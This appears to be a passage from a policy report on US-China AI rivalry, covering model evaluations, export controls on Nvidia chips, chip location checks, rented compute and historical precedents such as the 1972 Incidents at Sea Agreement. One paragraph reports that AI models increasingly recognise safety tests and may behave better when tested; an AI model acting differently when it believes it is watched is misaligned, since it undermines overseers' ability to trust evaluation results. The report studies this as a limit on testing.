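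Outside evaluators then confirmed a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) says that Japan's AI safety institute reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. A joint report on Chinese models by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that an American developer found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The committees' chairmen concluded that officials could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

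Zhipu was very probably already training or testing GLM-5.3 when CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2. Those results were accurate, but they described a model that Zhipu was about to replace. Washington learned about GLM-5.3 from Zhipu's announcement. CAISI could not have learned from the GLM-5.2 weights how much computing power Zhipu was giving the new model, or that Zhipu was training it with hacking in mind.

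The same limit applies to any laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use, whether to sell it later, speed up its own research or serve a government customer. CAISI's comparisons cover only models that developers in the two countries have made available, so they leave out both sides' internal models.

It is also hard to tell from a test how a model will behave outside it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models do. In one exercise, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This casts more doubt on safety results than on mathematics scores, because a model that recognises a mathematics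 test still has to find the answers.

Results also depend on the software around the model. The Israeli company A Security built a system of four cooperating agents and ran it with seven different models on web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models. This doesn't overturn CAISI's findings, because the tasks were easier than writing attacks on Chrome and some of the American models were cheaper versions. But a skilled team could get better results from a Chinese model than CAISI's standard agent does, so CAISI's scores are best read as a minimum.

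### Students, co-authors and conferences

People know things that no paper contains, such as which laboratory has run short of chips, which line of research has failed, and whether engineers take a safety rule seriously. Outsiders rarely know a company's secrets, and its employees may be unwilling to talk. Still, several judgements about Chinese hardware in the Asia Society's July 2026 report, including its forecast for a usable lithography machine, came from its contributors' conversations with Chinese contacts.

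American and Chinese researchers still write many papers together, but the number had almost stopped growing by the early 2020s. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 counted about four times as many joint AI papers in 2021 as in 2010. The number rose only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth of the period. Joint papers reveal more about university research than about frontier models, which companies build.

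The number of Chinese students at American universities fell by more than a quarter, from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. The pandemic caused much of the initial drop. Washington contributed by refusing visas to graduate students from universities it linked to the Chinese military, starting in 2020. In 2025 it threatened to revoke other Chinese students' visas. These totals cover every subject, so they are only a rough sign of the trend in AI.

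The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives a more dramatic figure, an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States, but does not give the number of migrants who came from China. The figure covers new arrivals, so it is compatible with Qian's finding that most Chinese-origin researchers already at American institutions have stayed. Together, the two findings suggest that Americans will have many colleagues who remember how Chinese laboratories worked some years ago, but fewer who have recently left one.

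Visa problems also affect conferences. In 2025 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, added a second site in Mexico City, partly for researchers who had trouble entering the United States.

Beijing has restricted travel from its side. In May 2026 The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that private AI companies were asking senior researchers to surrender their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets. The practice began at DeepSeek shortly after it released R1 and had since spread to other companies. It works as an exit ban but involves no court, and it is often unclear whether the company or the government has imposed it. Chinese authorities had earlier warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal technical information or that Washington might detain them to gain bargaining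 power.

Beijing has also limited what American investors can learn. In April 2026, Chinese government agencies told companies including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money in new funding rounds without clearance. Investors normally get financial accounts, plans and progress reports from the companies they fund. Washington's own limits on investment in Chinese AI had already reduced the information available this way.

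### What suppliers learn from their customers

The best argument that commerce brings insight comes from chipmaking machines. They need constant maintenance, and their makers' engineers often do the work inside the customer's plant. An engineer servicing a machine can see how heavily the plant uses it and may learn what the plant is trying to produce and how many of its chips are defective.

In October 2022 Washington barred "US persons", a category that includes American citizens wherever they work, from helping to develop or make certain advanced chips in China, even when no American product was involved (K&L Gates, *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls*, 2022). Until then, comparable restrictions on people had applied only to weapons of mass destruction.

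Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the rule forced American companies to pull their staff out of Chinese chip plants and "drastically reduced the visibility" that key industry players had into Chinese chipmaking. Triolo has long criticised the controls and is a partner at a consultancy that advises businesses, so the claim needs support from other sources.

News reports from October 2022 describe how chip toolmakers responded to new US export controls. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three main American toolmakers, were withdrawing employees from China's most advanced maker of memory chips. The South China Morning Post obtained a memo in which the Dutch company ASML told its American managers that it was still working out which plants the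 controls affected. An account published by WITA, a Washington trade association, said that the toolmakers had pulled support staff from nearly all the Chinese plants they served, including those of SMIC.

Americans employed by the Chinese companies left too. Semiconductor Digest described a series of reported resignations, some by senior managers. Fortune (2022) reported that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals with American citizenship, and that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, had told its American employees to stop research work at once.

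Triolo is right that many observers left, but it is less certain that Americans stayed away from the plants. The reports come from the first weeks, when companies were being cautious. The toolmakers kept selling equipment for older kinds of chip, and some of their engineers presumably went back to the plants that use it. The loss of observers probably matters most at the advanced plants that make AI chips, and it may be one reason why outsiders' estimates of Huawei's output vary so widely.

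Triolo's claim is also about companies rather than the government. An engineer's knowledge reaches Washington only if the employer passes it on, and a toolmaker that reported on its customers would soon lose them. American officials can ask companies for information or demand it, and intelligence agencies may have had sources in the plants. Public evidence doesn't show how much the government learned from companies and such sources before 2022, or how much of that insight it lost afterwards.

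Data centre operators know more about their customers than chip sellers do, and may be able to tell from usage patterns that a large training run is under way. But Washington does not automatically get the operator's records when the data centre is in Malaysia and belongs to a local company.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute could improve Washington's view of Chinese AI development for a time. Suppliers and operators that want licences will have to tell the Commerce Department about their Chinese customers, which would give officials better data than outside analysts have. But if the department refuses the licences, those customers will move their training to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, where no foreign operator keeps the records. Washington may therefore have to choose between limiting this computing power and monitoring it.

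American AI developers can also learn about Chinese laboratories from how those laboratories use American services. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A laboratory that asks millions of questions about one kind of programming is probably trying to improve its own model at it. Companies such as Anthropic see this traffic first. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint public statement about the practice. If American companies block it, they will protect their models but lose some of this information.

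American companies that use Chinese models often know more about them than the government does. The House committees had to ask Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for documents and internal evaluations. The committees found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. A company can modify a model, rename it and put it inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

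Even a company that hosts Chinese models may not have tested them. Microsoft announced in early 2025 that it had evaluated DeepSeek's R1 before offering it to customers. Just Security says that no other major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, and that Microsoft now tells customers it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly. The weights are on these companies' own servers, so no Chinese or American restriction prevents them from testing the models. The former official proposes giving CAISI $60 million a year, enough to test Chinese models regularly.

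### Official talks and intelligence

Governments can use talks to learn who has authority over AI on the other side, which dangers worry those officials and what they mean by the terms they use. They are unlikely to learn much about capability this way, because both sides have reasons to exaggerate some abilities and hide others. The two governments held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not meet again in that format under President Biden, so they had little time to learn from the exchange.

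Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 shows why it is useful to be able to ask Chinese officials what they mean. Xi called for openness, which some observers took as a decision to keep releasing model weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that the same language about openness appeared in a Chinese plan from 2017, before today's language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about security and control. Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who calls for AI to be safe may be thinking of accidents, foreign spies or political dissent. When Xi spoke of preventing a "loss of control", he may have meant a system escaping human command or something broader. American negotiators could ask their counterparts which meaning they intend, then check whether Chinese regulations fit the answer.

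Intelligence agencies presumably try to learn about unreleased models, chip stocks and military uses, where open sources are weakest. Only fragments of their work are public. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot obtained advanced American chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand, and that it built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. If he is right, the government or the American companies that informed it knew things about Moonshot's chip supply that the company's publications would not have shown. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so outsiders can't judge how good this intelligence is, though it apparently wasn't good enough to prevent the surprise over DeepSeek.

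### Chinese developers close some models

Released model weights are Washington's best source of information on Chinese AI, but some Chinese companies have begun to withhold theirs. In spring 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud service, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu already kept important models closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to money. Chinese laboratories have far less capital than American ones, and they can charge more easily for a model that nobody else can run.

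However, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8, while asking other companies that sell access to them for a share of the revenue. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu also published the weights of major new models during 2026.

Government restrictions could have a more lasting effect. Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The commerce ministry led the talks and, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), also consulted chip companies about controls on other advanced technologies.

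On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported the same month that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

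Under the exemption, American researchers could keep using everything Chinese laboratories have already published. The draft would affect later models, because a company that needs permission to release weights may delay or cancel the release. CAISI could still test a closed model through the developer's online service, but the developer could see the questions, block the account or change the model during the test. The testers also could not examine the weights for signs of how the company had trained the model, and would find it harder to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

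Webster concludes that Beijing has so far judged that the economic and reputational benefits of open weights exceed the risks. He thinks a serious incident could change this, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to develop a pathogen or to cause a disaster through hacking. Beijing might respond by requiring better safeguards instead of ending open releases. If it ended them for the most capable models, American evaluators would lose access to the weights when they had new reasons to examine them.

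## Does interdependence help governance or strengthen a rival?

Chinese AI companies still want American chips, and Washington has to decide which ones they may buy or rent. Some analysts think continued dependence would make AI easier to govern, because each side would have something to offer and something to lose. Others think the chips mainly help a rival catch up. American policy on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, came close to testing these views in 2025 and 2026. Washington offered the chips and Beijing mostly refused them, a result that fits neither view well.

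### The case for staying connected

A supplier can attach conditions to a sale, as BIS did in its January 2026 rule on H200 exports (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters had to list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

Washington could use the same method to promote safety, for example by requiring buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report serious accidents. It did not do so, and instead set conditions on military use, unauthorised access and the supply of chips to American customers.

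A second argument is that two countries have a reason to avoid a break if both would lose from it. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Triolo argued that American chip controls raise the risk of war. If either government believed the other was about to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage, it might attack the data centres involved. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American laboratories use. Triolo had developed this view with Graylin, and they concluded that nobody could win an AI arms race. Their argument implies that China would have more to lose from a war over Taiwan if its own companies relied on the same factories.

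The trade truce of late 2025 offers some evidence that interdependence restrains both governments. China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials were already complaining that too few magnets were arriving when Washington restricted rented compute in November 2026. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week. The harm each side could do to the other seems to have limited the dispute without preventing new restrictions,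 but American dependence on Chinese minerals also gave Beijing the means to coerce Washington.

A third argument is that if laboratories in both countries use the same chips and software, researchers can repeat each other's tests more easily, and a method for inspecting an Nvidia chip works in both places. Triolo wanted Chinese companies to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and China to participate fully in the network of government testing institutes. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who supports some export controls, pointed out that an attacker can divide a task between American and Chinese models so that neither developer sees the whole plan. He suggested common safety protocols and a way to share information about suspicious use.

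Shared hardware matters less for joint safety work than its supporters suggest. CAISI already tests Chinese models on its own servers, whatever chips the developer used. Joint testing requires willing partners and access to models, and neither depends on Nvidia's sales in China. Shared chips would help more with checking how a developer trained a model, because those checks would have to work on the hardware itself.

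### The case for restriction

Selling chips to China strengthens its companies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. With these chips, Chinese cloud companies could also compete with American ones abroad.

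American chips can help the Chinese military even if it never buys them. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), an analysis for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, draws on a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. The documents contain requests for AI to identify targets, combine data from many sensors and help commanders make decisions. DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in the documents.

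Triolo had written that China's leading developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That may be true, but it does not answer Bresnick's point, because an army can download an open-weight model without any connection to its developer. Bresnick acknowledged that some military uses, particularly recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips. He regarded export controls as a way to gain time.

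People who favour restriction also doubt that sales would keep China dependent. Bresnick described Beijing's strategy as a portfolio, in which Chinese companies use the best foreign chips they can get while the government pays to replace them. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and has told chip factories to buy half their tools at home. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and several other industries without being provoked by comparable American export controls. He concluded that relaxing chip controls would subsidise China's effort to replace American chips.

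Some advocates of restriction hope a large lead would eventually produce an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in AI and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He suggested that its adversaries might then find themselves "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Even without an agreement, a lead could give American developers more time for safety testing, if competition among them allowed it.

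A country that is far behind has a reason to want limits on the leader, but the leader has less reason to offer them, which weakens the bargaining argument. A limit that held both countries at their current level would also make the weaker country's disadvantage permanent, and some Chinese commentators already suspect that Washington wants this. Triolo objected that a growing American lead could frighten Beijing into acting recklessly. Amodei's plan would need a lead that Beijing considered impossible to close but not an immediate threat, and such a lead may not exist.

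### How large is the gap in chip production?

Feith estimated that in 2026 Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and American companies the equivalent of about 6.89 million. The figures come from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which collected analysts' estimates and converted them to a common unit.

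The two ends of the Huawei range came from analysts who disagreed about whether production would rise or fall. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to fall from 146,000 B300 equivalents in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

Analysts mostly derive such figures by estimating how many silicon wafers Chinese factories can process, how many processors fit on each wafer and what share of them will work. That share, the yield, is very uncertain, with estimates for Huawei's AI chips ranging from 5 to 20 percent. Memory supply also limits production. IFP expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, equivalent to about 55,000 B300s.

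Nobody had direct evidence that China could make AI chips in volume on its own. Everyone known to have taken apart a Huawei AI chip had found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the US tightened its rules.

Epoch AI later produced a higher estimate by adding up the chips Huawei would make with each source of memory. It assumed Huawei would make 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 from old stockpiles and smuggled parts, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. It then multiplied the number of each type by that type's processing power relative to an H100.

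| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Comparison | Huawei's share of the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents | 6.89 million from American companies | 1 to 2% |
| McGuire, generous case, December 2025 | 2 million chips | 6.75 million more powerful chips from Nvidia | about 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents | 5.9 million chips from Nvidia, or 23 million H100 equivalents | under 4%, and 6% at most |

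Huawei's chip output turned out to be hard to predict. For 2025, McGuire had assumed 800,000 chips, a deliberately generous figure that was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later concluded that Huawei had made about that many. But Nvidia's production was so much larger that Huawei's share stayed in single digits either way.

These comparisons also leave out other Chinese chipmakers. According to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC, Huawei sold about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sold in China in 2025. If the others match Huawei again in 2026, China's total would probably still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

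Both sides can cite these numbers. A severe shortage makes American chips valuable to Chinese companies, which should give Washington leverage. It also means imported chips would add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese chips, because Chinese factories could still sell everything they made. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cautions that developers can make up for some missing hardware with more efficient models.

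### Washington offers, Beijing refuses

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from its H20 chip in China in 2024, according to Brookings. When the Commerce Department stopped the sales in April 2025, the company wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed its decision in July. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

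In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese companies ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

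The Chinese government was less keen. Officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200, as Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported. In January they limited purchases to special cases such as university research.

By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*).

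Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July. Officials told companies that they might be allowed to buy H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their remaining allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

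About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in three months, and that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from the H200. The sales still meant that Brookings's June claim that American companies had zero share of China's AI chip market was out of date by the autumn.

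### Who predicted this?

David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, had argued that dependence on American hardware would discourage Chinese companies from developing their own. The same argument gave Beijing a reason to keep the chips out, so nobody found out whether plentiful H200s would have slowed Huawei down.

Supporters of restriction also misjudged Beijing. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington had just offered a better chip, and Beijing blocked most purchases of it too. Feith suggested that some Chinese officials might be holding out for Blackwells. That is possible but hard to test, because the same explanation could fit almost any refusal.

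IFP had predicted that Chinese import bans would be short-lived or reduced in scope, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. The exceptions Beijing made in the summer fit the prediction of reduced scope, but large-scale imports remained blocked more than a year after the H20 ban.

The best forecast came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected Beijing to control how many foreign chips entered the country and to use them as a stopgap while its own production grew. Oxford Economics made a similar forecast, also in February, in *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026). It expected H200 sales to have little effect on China's pursuit of self-sufficiency.

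Washington appears to have had much more leverage over Chinese companies than over their government. Companies wanted H200 chips badly enough that the unofficial price of an eight-chip server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). But the government decided whether they could import the chips, and it was willing to accept slower AI development to help Chinese chipmakers. People who argue for interdependence will therefore overestimate American influence if they count only what companies would lose.

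### Did the controls cause China to replace American chips?

China was pursuing self-reliance in chips before the export controls, so it would probably have tried to replace American chips eventually even without the controls. Brookings compares Beijing's refusal of H200 chips with its treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, long before the chip controls, China denied Visa and Mastercard licences for domestic payments so that a weaker Chinese network, UnionPay, could grow. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024.

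The controls do seem to have made Beijing act more urgently. For years after it adopted self-reliance as a goal, it let Chinese companies buy nearly all of their AI chips from Nvidia. Chan thinks the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and chipmaking tools, and the Biden administration's broader controls of 2022 and 2023, made self-sufficiency a much higher priority. Chinese AI laboratories then had to work with Chinese chipmakers on hardware and software they had been able to ignore. Washington had also banned the H20 without warning only months before China refused it, which gave Beijing a fresh example of the danger of relying on American supply.

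Huawei's progress could also explain the timing. Protecting a Chinese chipmaker makes more sense once it has usable chips to sell, and by 2025 Huawei had them. Beijing might have started restricting Nvidia around then even if Washington had never imposed controls.

Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held about 90 percent before the controls. Market share alone can't show whether Chinese production grew, because the domestic share rises automatically when foreign supply falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia sells 90 chips and Chinese companies sell 10. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to 15 and Chinese production does not change, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 40 percent. Production figures are better evidence of substitution. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000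 chips to 1.5 million, though much of that growth depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts.

The evidence best fits the view that the controls accelerated a policy China already had. How much they accelerated it is unknown, because nobody can observe a China that never faced them. The H200 episode does show that lifting a control may not undo its effects. Even if continued supply would have kept China dependent in 2018, Beijing had learned to distrust the supplier by the time of the 2025 offer.

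### Chips that report their location

American officials do not know how many of America's most advanced chips have reached China illegally. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report any they suspect have reached a prohibited user. Companies could comply by inspecting data centres, collecting sworn statements or having the chips respond to location checks over the internet.

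Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to do the last of these. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which returns a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China.

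A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network congestion could have caused it. Tang and Tran report that early versions of the technology could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That would make it hard to tell a chip in northern Vietnam from one across the Chinese border. Officials could still use the results to decide which data centres to inspect, and a chip that stopped replying would also be suspicious.

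The main US semiconductor industry association called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) also reports that researchers at Georgetown University found that location signals were the cheapest of the permitted methods.

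Nvidia already had a suitable tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, although it had not yet become law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that they also included the Match Act, on chipmaking tools, and the AI Overwatch Act. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports.

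Location checks would help Washington track where American chips are, but not what their owners do with them. They would also make the chips less attractive in China. In July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden functions in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". Beijing also had commercial reasons to reject the H20, so its alarm may have been partly for show, but the American proposal gave it a plausible public justification. Tang and Tran warn more generally that monitoring conditions are enforceable because the two countries depend on each other, and that such conditions can end that interdependence sooner.

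If Washington does not want Chinese companies to have the chips, Chinese distrust matters little, and the checks would help catch smugglers in third countries. If it wants China to keep buying American chips, the checks work against that goal.

A location check also cannot turn a chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate. That would come much closer to the remote control that Beijing says it fears, and buyers in friendly countries might object too.

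### Older chips, rented access or separation

Washington tried allowing China to buy an older chip, the H200, which was two generations behind Nvidia's newest design. But an older chip is still useful to a buyer who has nothing better. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Tang and Tran estimated that this was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. They also thought Washington would struggle to check whether its conditions were being met once the chips were in China. After a sale, Washington's only leverage is the threat to withhold the next shipment.

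Triolo proposed a narrower version in 2025, in which Washington would relax controls on inference chips as a gesture of good faith. Beijing's later decisions have made that offer less valuable. It refused the H20, which was good for inference, and the exceptions it made for the H200 were for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Washington would now have to relax controls on chips for training, which it most wants to protect.

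Full separation would give the United States the largest lead in computing power, if it could enforce the controls. IFP assumed that American customers would get three-quarters of the 6.89 million B300 equivalents produced in 2026, or about 5.17 million, while China would make 167,000, giving the United States a 31-fold advantage. If smugglers brought in chips equal to 4 percent of American production, or about 276,000, China's total would rise to 443,000 and the advantage would fall below 12-fold. Rented compute, which the calculation leaves out, would reduce the advantage further. If Washington approved sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, in line with Nvidia's former share of business in China, the advantage would be about fourfold.

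A complete cut-off would also leave Washington with less to withhold in a later negotiation. Washington could still offer to restore access, but Beijing's response to the H200 suggests the offer might not be worth much. China would have less reason to keep supplying rare earths, and American companies and officials would lose another source of information about Chinese developers.

Renting out access to chips preserves more control than selling them. The chips stay outside China, and the operator measures their use for billing and can end the service immediately. Tang and Tran's working group of specialists discussed a tiered system, with strict screening for the newest chips and easier access to older ones. Members thought it would be "quite doable" for data centres overseas, because the US government can attach conditions to the export of the chips. They were less sure about data centres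 in the United States, where no export takes place.

Customers could try to evade the limits by splitting a large job across several accounts. If a job could run across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the reporting threshold at a tenth of the size that worried them. Operators would then need to compare activity across accounts, which would expose more of what ordinary companies and researchers were doing. Some members thought thresholds could still stay well above normal use, since training a frontier model takes far more computing power than most other work.

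Rented compute still helps Chinese developers train better models, which is the main objection to it. It also gives Beijing a reason to build a replacement. When Washington restricted rented compute in November 2026, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers.

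Conditional renting would still be the most practical of these options for a government that wanted to use American chips to improve AI safety. An operator could require a customer to test a new model for dangerous abilities and suspend the service if the customer refused, which a company that has already sold its chips cannot do. BIS could include this requirement in the licences that existing operators need by mid-February 2027. Chinese developers would then have to decide whether American computing power was worth the scrutiny, and Beijing would have to decide whether to let them accept the requirement.

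## Have rivals shared safety work before?

Rival countries have worked together on safety before. The US and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding. American officials showed the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s on guarding nuclear material, and the two countries' disease-control agencies collaborated for decades.

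Rivals shared rules of conduct and simple devices most easily. Work that needed long contact between specialists could achieve more but was easier to stop, and political decisions did more to stop it than any proven leak from the work.

### Two navies agree on conduct at sea

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. Neither government wanted a captain's mistake to start a war. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate an agreement, because they discussed practical matters and avoided political publicity.

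The Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids simulating attacks on the other side's ships, shining lights at their bridges and dropping hazardous objects near them. Ships watching the other fleet must keep a safe distance. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet once a year to review them.

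Moscow wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the US Navy refused. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the agreement was possible only because the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct instead, on the promise that they could raise the issue of minimum distances again. The two sides still had not settled that issue 45 years later.

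Neither navy had to reveal anything secret. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the American admiral in charge told his delegation before the first review, in 1973, to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. The Americans did learn which of their own habits alarmed the Soviets. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after American complaints, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

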